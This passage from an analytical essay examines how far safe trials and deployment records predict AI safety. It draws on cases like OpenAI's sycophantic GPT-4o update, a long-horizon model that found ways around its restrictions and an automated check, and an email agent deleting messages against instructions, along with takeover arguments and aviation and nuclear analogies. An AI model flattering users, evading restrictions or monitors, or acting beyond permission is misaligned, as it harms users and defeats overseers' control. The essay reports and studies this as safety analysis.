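Academic tests had not helped much. Some covered a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations. Others lumped everything together as "toxicity" or used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what a model will write when someone asks it for an advertisement. OpenAI built its own tests and filters from what it had seen. Its original fear of influence campaigns may still have been justified, because it counted only the misuse it detected. A competent campaign would try to stay hidden, so it would be harder to notice than a spammer sending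 thousands of similar advertisements.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it expected to make the model more helpful. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an OpenAI update made a model flatter its users. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, and the new reward weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

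A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because it would still have measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. OpenAI acknowledged that it had underestimated how many people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice, where flattery does the most damage. It has since added tests for flattery and said that concerns like those its expert testers raised could block future releases.

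### Failures on long tasks

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during this use the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

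When earlier models hit an access restriction, they stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions said to submit them to a public site. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions and then posted publicly. In another case, an automated check blocked it, and it found a way past the check while openly explaining what it was doing.

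OpenAI's tests had missed this partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can still lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. Earlier models had stayed within their restrictions partly because they gave up early, so their clean record was weak evidence of how a model would behave if it spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions.

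OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since then.

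OpenAI presents this as a success for starting small and watching closely, and in several respects it was. Staff found the problem before any customer had the model, and they could still switch it off. OpenAI also quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. That was harmless in this case, but closing the submission would also have come too late if it had contained something more sensitive.

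Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the report, but doubts that it fixed the underlying problem. He thinks the model broke its restrictions because it put finishing the task above following its instructions. He argues that better memory does not change that priority, and that a monitor catches attempts without removing the reason for them. He warns that a developer who only patches each new incident is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI says its training also reduced the model's tendency to act without permission, but its replay measured how much the safeguards caught. The report does not include the reduction in attempts, the figure that would do the most to settle the disagreement.

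Agents have lost track of instructions outside OpenAI as well. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had used an open-source agent called OpenClaw for weeks to sort a test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real email and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she said so. It started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed the contents to fit into the model's working memory. The test inbox was apparently too small for this to happen, so more weeks of testing on it would probably not have exposed the fault.

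### Incidents without a count of uses

None of these incidents shows how often the failure happens, because that depends on how many times people used the system. Waymo publishes its mileage along with its crashes, but OpenAI does not say how many sessions its staff ran in the weeks after it restored access. If they ran 300 comparable sessions without a serious evasion, the rule of three would put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With 30,000 sessions, the rate would be below 0.01%. Either estimate would also depend on which evasions the company counts as serious.

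Experiments can measure how often something happens, but only in the situations that researchers set up. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University ran agents through thousands of tests and found that the agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. That figure would apply to an ordinary office only if its work resembled the tests. Yue's experience came from real use, but it was a single case, so it cannot show how often such problems occur.

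Unless the law requires a company to report an incident, the company decides whether to disclose it. It has obvious reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing failures, but it may also have a reason to publicise some of them, because a story about a model breaking out of its restrictions makes the model seem very capable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not share its July report from its official account because it worried that people would see the report as hype. Counting published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare developers, and would penalise the more candid ones.

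Developers also have to notice an incident before they can disclose it. Mowshowitz observes that when models have broken out of their restrictions, they have mostly done so to report that they had finished a task, which makes the escape easy to spot. If a model broke out for another reason and did not announce the escape, the developer might never find out. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery, so OpenAI heard about it within days, but a subtle error in financial advice could go unnoticed for much longer.

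### How quickly the findings expire

METR published its second set of results on 24 February 2026, five days after Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial. By the time researchers have recruited people, watched them work and analysed the data, the model they studied is often one that few people still use.

Reports of what AI cannot do become outdated fastest. In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking GPT-4 to transcribe data from an old PDF and graph it. The model struggled with figures in vertical columns, and its graphs were wrong. A few months later, he tried the same task with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both were almost flawless. Mollick expected such changes to seem sudden to users even when models improve gradually, because a small improvement may make a tool reliable enough to use.

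He recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of things AI definitely cannot do yet but almost can, and retrying them whenever a new model comes out. The accounting office could put the annual accounts on its list. It would save the files from a past year for which it knows the right answer, along with the agent's instructions and tools and the standard for a pass. Each new model would attempt the same job on a copy of the files, without access to the bank. The office could cross the job off the list after one success, but it would need more evidence before relying on the model to do it.

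The office should also retest the jobs it already delegates, because a new model may fail at something the old one did well. When a model fails a task with last year's instructions, the instructions may be the cause, as GPT-3's arithmetic scores showed, so someone should occasionally try a different approach.

Epoch's October test originally included making a basic chart, but Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Models have improved even faster at other tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

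Findings about unsafe behaviour do not go out of date as predictably as findings about capability. A more capable model will usually make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but OpenAI's model got around its restrictions because it was more persistent than its predecessors. A company can remove flattery from one version and bring it back in another by changing the training rewards. Old incidents are therefore worth keeping as tests even after a model has passed them.

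The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to list. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick judged that the new model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. Anyone can check whether a model has copied numbers correctly from a PDF, but Epoch had to ask professional chart designers whether a model's chart made its point clearly.

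## Failures that leave no second trial

When OpenAI's most persistent model got around its restrictions, the company paused it, retrained it and let staff try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to do the same. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about artificial superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. The book's thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*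 (2025), the book claims that the default outcome is that people lose control.

The part of their argument that concerns experience has four premises:

- If a superintelligence turned against people and won, nobody could correct the mistake.
- The danger begins only once a system is capable enough to win.
- Every earlier test is a test of a system that could not have won, so good behaviour in it is weak evidence about a system that can.
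- Engineers rarely get something new and complicated right the first time.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals.

### Losing the means of correction

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976, to illustrate the problem. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, so its engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to block correction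 deliberately, since people who could switch it off or retrain it would be in its way.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any AI will get into that position. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful inventions. They also distinguish an AI's ability from its power. In their view, people decide how much power to give a system, and they will want to see it work reliably in less critical settings before trusting it with important decisions. The accounting office follows the same policy when it lets the agent match invoices but not make payments.

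The policy protects people only from systems that wait for permission. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that gets onto the internet without authorisation and pays a person to do physical work for it. Part of this is now less speculative. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. That is still a long way from defeating humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that no system will ever be able to. But their reassurance depends heavily on computer security, which AI is currently making harder.

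The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks exactly when a try becomes critical. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the point as the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four ways this could happen:

| Who could disempower humanity | How people might avoid the situation |
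|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Keep power spread widely enough that the rest of the world can stop any single agent |
| Several agents that coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Many agents that each seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very difficult, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Many agents that each seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

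Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever gets such an advantage. Preventing a group of agents from getting one is harder, because people may need one superintelligent agent to defend a network against another, and the defenders and attackers together might then be able to take over. Yudkowsky doubts that agents can be relied on to restrain one another, because he expects superintelligent agents to negotiate a deal among themselves that leaves people out. He points out that if people relied on this scheme and it failed, they would not get to try a better one.

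### Gradual progress and sudden danger

OpenAI used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, which is partly why it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. By 2025, its view had changed. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If progress is continuous, the company argues, developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before, so deployment helps safety. But it cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

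*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which MIRI published as one author's view, objects that continuous progress need not be slow. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself expects the transformation to begin within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to be more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. MIRI's example of fast progress is Go, where programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players in the world within about a year.

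Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its borders before the Second World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through, which would give them time to respond. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but they moved faster than the French could correct their plan. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether people can learn from one step before the next.

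Smooth progress can also cross a threshold. Suppose that the chance of a new model defeating everyone who tries to stop it rises steadily from 1% to 99% over many releases. At some point, somebody will run the first model that could succeed, and it may look much like the model before it.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz supports gradual deployment for now but expects abrupt changes, in which new abilities appear and old safeguards stop working at the same time. He approves of how OpenAI released GPT-2 because the company tested whether the model was dangerous while it could still withdraw the model. He thinks gradual deployment is a good policy only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop".

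OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, now sounds closer to these critics than the company's 2025 statement did. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. As the continuity view holds, a series of systems gives developers more chances to learn than a single leap would, but it does not guarantee that they will learn enough in time.

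### What safe trials can reveal

Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to lending somebody ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion. A clever thief would repay the ten dollars. The test is safe because so little is at stake, but that also makes it a poor test of what the person would do with a billion.

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, which are situations where it has no real chance of taking control. They need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it does have that chance, and they cannot check this directly without taking the risk. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. With AI, he sees several things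 that make such confidence harder to justify:

- An AI's work may be too complicated for people to tell whether it behaved well.
- Developers may be able to recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away. They still cannot stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, for instance.
- Some situations are unavailable for testing, such as how an AI would act if it were much more intelligent.
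- The AI may deliberately mislead its testers.
- Nobody fully understands how the AI reaches its decisions.

As AI becomes more capable, fewer situations are safe for testing it. A system that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous on any ordinary network, and one that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous in any long conversation.

Developers can test an AI in ways that nobody can test a friend. They can put it through a huge variety of situations at computer speed and change one detail at a time to find out what causes a bad response. They can then train it differently and repeat the tests. Carlsmith thinks AIs may soon be tested much more thoroughly than people are, even people in positions of great trust.

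Many researchers also hope that smaller failures will give warning. Sam Marks, whose reply to *AGI Ruin* appears in the comments on *Irretrievability*, expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers would then have some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods. Carlsmith adds that developers might learn from catching an AI that is trying to take over.

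Yudkowsky accepts that some problems will appear early but expects others to appear too late. He guesses that deliberate deception is about average in how early it emerges, so about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after deception does. He makes clear that he is guessing from ignorance, and the true share could be much smaller. His better example is an AI that finds it has a real opportunity to overpower its developers, because that kind of problem may not arise until the opportunity is real. Researchers could try to create late problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work in a more powerful system.

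Without these warnings, a clean test record is no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to be dangerous, meaning that it would seize control if it could. A safe model passes every test. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing itself in each test, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 tests, so a clean record raises the odds that the model is safe from even to about 150 to 1. If a dangerous model never reveals itself, it also passes every test, and the odds stay even however long the testing continues.

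In practice the developer will not know which kind of dangerous model to expect. Let q be the probability that a dangerous model would give no sign in any safe test. Then

largest possible improvement in the odds = 1 / q

If q is 10%, even an endless clean record cannot raise the odds that the model is safe above 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that it is dangerous. More tests of the same kind cannot lower q, so the developer has to look for different evidence, such as signs of what the model is thinking.

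OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He thinks it may be possible to overcome these problems, partly by combining the method with monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

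### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show that new engineering tends to fail. The $813 million NASA spacecraft went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought fuel and oxidiser vapours had most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics very well. But its ground tests did not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

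People sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as they did with the Moon landing, which is Carlsmith's example. He attributes such successes to practice in settings that are less risky but similar enough to teach the necessary lessons. Even Viking 1 is an awkward example for Yudkowsky, since it was the first American spacecraft to attempt a landing on Mars, and it worked for six years before the fatal update. A commenter on *Irretrievability* notes that Germany also had only one chance to carry out its plan in 1940, and succeeded. Having a single chance makes failure more serious, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. A list of famous failures doesn't show this either, just as Sibly and Walker's bridge disasters could not show how often a daring design collapses.

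Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that engineers who succeed the first time usually understand what they are building. He compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict what a new one would do. Pachocki would probably dislike the comparison, but he acknowledges that the field has no satisfactory theory of how AI behaviour carries over to new situations and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

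Other critics attack Yudkowsky's confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects his argument that it is more than 98% likely. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. These criticisms weaken the claim of near-certainty more than the argument for caution, because even a 5% chance of a final failure would be a good reason not to find out by trying.

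### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Nuclear physicists faced a similar problem before the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945. During the bomb's development, Edward Teller calculated that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nuclei, releasing more heat and setting off the rest of the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took his concern to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in the calculation and later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

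According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026), the scientists had concluded well before the test that it would not kill everyone, contrary to a popular version of the story in which they went ahead without knowing. Some unease remained, though. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw how long the flash lasted, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report in 1946. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

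safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If this ratio stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would stay nearby and heat the air. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean could increase the danger.

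Even on these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, which it reached at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take all the energy from more than a million kilograms of fissile material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicists still regretted the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommended further work. Bethe (1946), writing for the public that March, called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

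On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that the designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected most of the energy to come from lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium. A neutron (n) splits it into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. They had not expected lithium-7, which made up the rest, to contribute much. But it also produced tritium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains. The two reactions are:

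lithium-6 + n → tritium + helium

lithium-7 + n → tritium + helium + n

Only fast neutrons can cause the second reaction, but a fusion explosion produces many of them. The prediction was 60% to 67% too low. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, exposed about 665 residents to excessive radiation, and forced the evacuation of several atolls.

In both cases, physicists lacked good data on an important reaction. Teller and his colleagues estimated the danger to the atmosphere by replacing the missing data with the worst values they could justify. The Castle Bravo designers used their best estimate, which was wrong about lithium-7. If they had also calculated the yield assuming that all the lithium would produce tritium, they could have planned the evacuation around a much higher figure. Even worst-case assumptions give incomplete protection, because they cover only the reactions that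 somebody has thought of.

The United States could correct its calculations after Castle Bravo, although the islanders could not undo their exposure. A similar error about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have left nobody to correct it. The Trinity physicists could rule out that outcome in advance because they understood how energy moves through hot air. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the worst that a new model might do, so for now they are closer to the position of the Castle Bravo designers.

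### How much carries over

Experience is still useful. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". A comment on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* distinguishes having "no opportunity to experiment" from being unable to retry after a failure, two claims that people often confuse. Only the inability to retry follows from the argument. Experience alone therefore cannot justify a step whose failure would be final. The developer also needs a reason to believe that the earlier trials are comparable with that step. This could come from a theory, from inspecting the model's internal workings, or from safeguards that would hold even if the model turned against people.

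Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument's starting premise because they don't expect any AI to gain that much power. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) asks people who share their doubts to consider separately how worried they would be if those doubts turned out to be wrong.

People who do expect such systems disagree mostly about whether safe behaviour beforehand is weak evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, thinks developers can learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Yudkowsky's defenders there reply that he has never denied that people can learn something, and that the question is whether they can learn enough. Another commenter concludes that the dispute must be about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that this can't be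 determined from Yudkowsky's historical analogies. This seems right, since Mars Observer shows that ground tests can miss something fatal, but not how much tests of one AI model will miss about the next.

Evidence about AI itself can help show how well lessons from earlier models carry over to more capable ones. If a remedy for bad behaviour in one model keeps working in more capable models, or if developers correctly predict which new problems will appear, then more carries over than Yudkowsky fears. If models behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, less carries over. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The behaviour of OpenAI's persistent model came to light while only staff were using it, which is the kind of warning that optimists hope for, but the good record of earlier models had not predicted it. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to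 a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against their training. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not keep up with intelligence.

All of these observations concern models that could not have taken control, and there are few comparable generations to learn from. The first success with a model that could take control would be much better evidence. Carlsmith thinks we would learn something meaningful from it about the developer's whole approach, and that the model could then help make its successors safe. But deploying each more powerful successor would be another irreversible step. If ten such steps each carried a 1% risk, the chance of an irrecoverable failure would be nearly 10%.

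## Widening the permitted range in steps

Deploying the first AI that could take control would be an extreme case. Usually an operator has seen a system work well within one boundary and wants permission to widen that boundary slightly. Twin-engine airliners are a useful example, because regulators have let them fly further from land in steps since 1985 and have published what an aircraft must achieve at each step.

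### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but if that engine also stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to ditch. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires commercial aircraft with fewer than three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. The rule dates from the era of piston engines, which broke down much more often than jets. *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013), a law review article, traces the history of the exception to the rule, known as ETOPS or extended operations.

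The exception grew in steps. *ETOPS Redefined* (Chiles, 2007) describes an early allowance of 75 minutes in the Caribbean, then 120 minutes from 1985, which opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine jets. A later revision allowed 180 minutes, and the FAA eventually permitted 207 in special cases. AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever* dates the 180-minute limit to 1988 and estimates that it opened about 95% of the planet. Fuel savings gave airlines a strong reason to ask for longer limits. One airline saved about 7,000 pounds of fuel an hour between Boston and Paris by switching from a three-engine jet to a twin-engine Boeing 767.

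The permitted time depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight across the worldwide fleet. The second column below gives the rates in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The third gives the chance that the remaining engine would also shut down during one full-length diversion, if the two engines fail independently.

| Permitted time from an airport | Highest acceptable shutdown rate | Chance of losing the second engine |
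|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 per 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 per 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| Over 180 minutes (here 330) | 1 per 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 18,000 |

The engines had to improve enough to make up for the longer diversions, so the risk in each diversion did not rise.

Regulators could not have measured the rate of the accident they were worried about, in which both engines stop, because it is too rare. On a seven-hour flight at the 180-minute standard, the chance that one engine stops is about 1 in 3,600, and the chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, so both would stop on about 1 in 60 million flights. According to Boeing (2015), airlines had made more than 5.5 million extended twin-engine flights by the time the rules changed in 2007. Even if none of those flights had lost both engines, regulators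 using the rule of three could only have put an upper bound of about 1 in 1.8 million on the rate. Single-engine shutdowns, however, are common enough to count. The FAA normally asks for at least 250,000 engine-hours of service, in which an engine at the 180-minute standard would shut down about five times.

This shortcut assumes that failures are independent, which was not true of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Engines can also stop for a shared reason. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 lost both engines in flight because its crew and ground staff had miscalculated the fuel. The extended-operations rules therefore restrict airlines from letting one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single visit, since a mistake might be repeated.

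The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with 180-minute approval, without having to build up a service record first, through a route known as "early ETOPS". Under the 2007 version of this route, a manufacturer must list the problems its earlier aircraft had and show how the new design prevents them. It must also run the engine through at least 3,000 simulated flights, flight-test the whole aircraft, and report and resolve problems until the fleet has built up 250,000 engine-hours.

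The 3,000 simulated flights are weak evidence by themselves. If the engine completes them all without a shutdown, the upper bound on the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 1,000 per flight, while the 180-minute standard allows about 1 in 7,000 for each engine on a seven-hour flight. The rest of the confidence has to come from the claim that the new engine resembles older ones without their known faults. This "no worse than before" argument is much better than the one the Therac-25's makers had, because the manufacturer has to go through the old failures one by one and the regulator keeps checking afterwards.

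The 2007 rule also created a way to go beyond 180 minutes and, for the first time, applied extended-operations requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. Engine failure was no longer the only concern, because an aircraft several hours from land also needs, for example, a system that can suppress a cargo fire until it lands, however many engines it has. Widening a limit because one kind of failure has become rare can lead to another kind that the old limit prevented.

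### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The FAA could count shutdowns, but the operator of a new system may have no failures to count. Kalra and Paddock showed how little a failure-free record proves about a car's long-term death rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask an easier question: if a system has run safely for a while, over what further period can its operator be confident that it will cause no accident? They call that period the confidence horizon.

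Let P be the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident. Otherwise, it has a fault that causes one with the same unknown probability q in every trial. Suppose it has now completed n trials safely. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got this far, which is (1 − q)^n. The chance that a faulty system would get this far and then through k times as many trials again is x^(k+1). Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the next k × n trials will also be safe:

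(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues assume the value that gives the lowest answer:

chance of k times as much further safe operation ≥ minimum over x of (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Suppose that P is 0.9 and that the operator wants to run the system for five times as long as it has already run. If the possible fault is severe, with x at 0.1, it would almost certainly have shown itself by now, and the formula gives 99%. If the fault is very mild, with x at 0.99, it probably won't appear in the next period either, and the formula gives over 99%. The worst case lies between these, at x ≈ 0.69:

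(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69^6) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

A fault like this has a good chance of having stayed hidden so far and an 84% chance of causing an accident during the next five periods. So after one safe year, the operator can be at least 94% confident of five more. However long the system runs, the chance that it ever causes an accident is at most 10%, because a system without a dangerous fault never causes one.

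The table shows how much prior confidence an operator needs to be 95% confident about a given amount of further operation. The last column applies to a fleet that grows steadily.

| Further operation, as a multiple of the record | Prior confidence needed | Further time for a growing fleet, as a multiple of time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
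| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

A system's operating record supports short extensions much better than long ones. An operator who at first gives the system only even odds of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95% confident about extending the record by 20%. To be that confident about going a hundred times beyond the record, the operator needs to have been about 95% confident at the start that the system had no such faults, so the record adds almost nothing.

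Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains why regulators can reasonably approve airliner software that no test could prove safe. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but only about a thousand before approval. At approval, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues offer this as a model of what regulators already do in effect, and propose asking regulators whether they find it plausible.

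P is the weakest part of the formula. Engineers are usually confident in a system before they put it into service, and Bishop and colleagues give two examples of how wrong they can be. Early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If an operator sets P at 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5, the formula will allow far too large a step.

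### Why growth uses up the safe period

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as a number of miles or flights. A larger fleet gets through it sooner.

Suppose that a company adds the same number of cars every month. After twice as many months it has twice as many cars on the road, so the total distance they have driven is four times as great. In general the total grows with the square of the time. If the record supports five times as much further driving, the total can grow sixfold, which takes √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long as the programme has run so far. The remaining safe period is therefore

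√(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45

times the period already completed. After one safe year, the company has about 17 months instead of five years.

A safety record supports confidence for less time if the fleet expands suddenly than if it expands gradually. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an operator runs five vehicles for two years without an accident and can then be 95% confident of another 600 accident-free vehicle-months. That covers ten years if the fleet stays at five vehicles, but only ten months if the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the operator adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered never falls below about 15 months, and it grows again as the larger fleet builds up its own record.

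Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If the total past use of an AI product doubles every three months, it grows sixfold in under eight months. The horizon stays the same no matter how long the product has been on the market, because recent use always makes up most of the record. An operator who wants more warning has to slow the growth or find another source of confidence.

### What a changing model does to the calculation

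Bishop and colleagues say their formula clearly applies to machines such as an automated crane in a factory, which does one well-understood job and rarely changes. For cars on public roads, they think it holds only for short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade makes the car no less safe. Fewer of the formula's assumptions hold for frontier models than for cars.

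A deployment record is a guide to future failures only if the chance of failure stays the same, so a company that replaces its model or changes the safeguards has to show that the old record still applies. A developer can wrongly believe that an update does no harm, as the retraining of GPT-4o showed.

The formula also requires future trials to resemble past ones, but people who widen an AI agent's permissions usually want it to do something different. If the accounting agent matches invoices for a year without a serious mistake, the office has a case for letting it match five years' worth, but almost no evidence about whether to let it make payments. The FAA could extend the permitted flying time from land and keep relying on the record because aircraft use the same engines in much the same way at three hours from land as at two.

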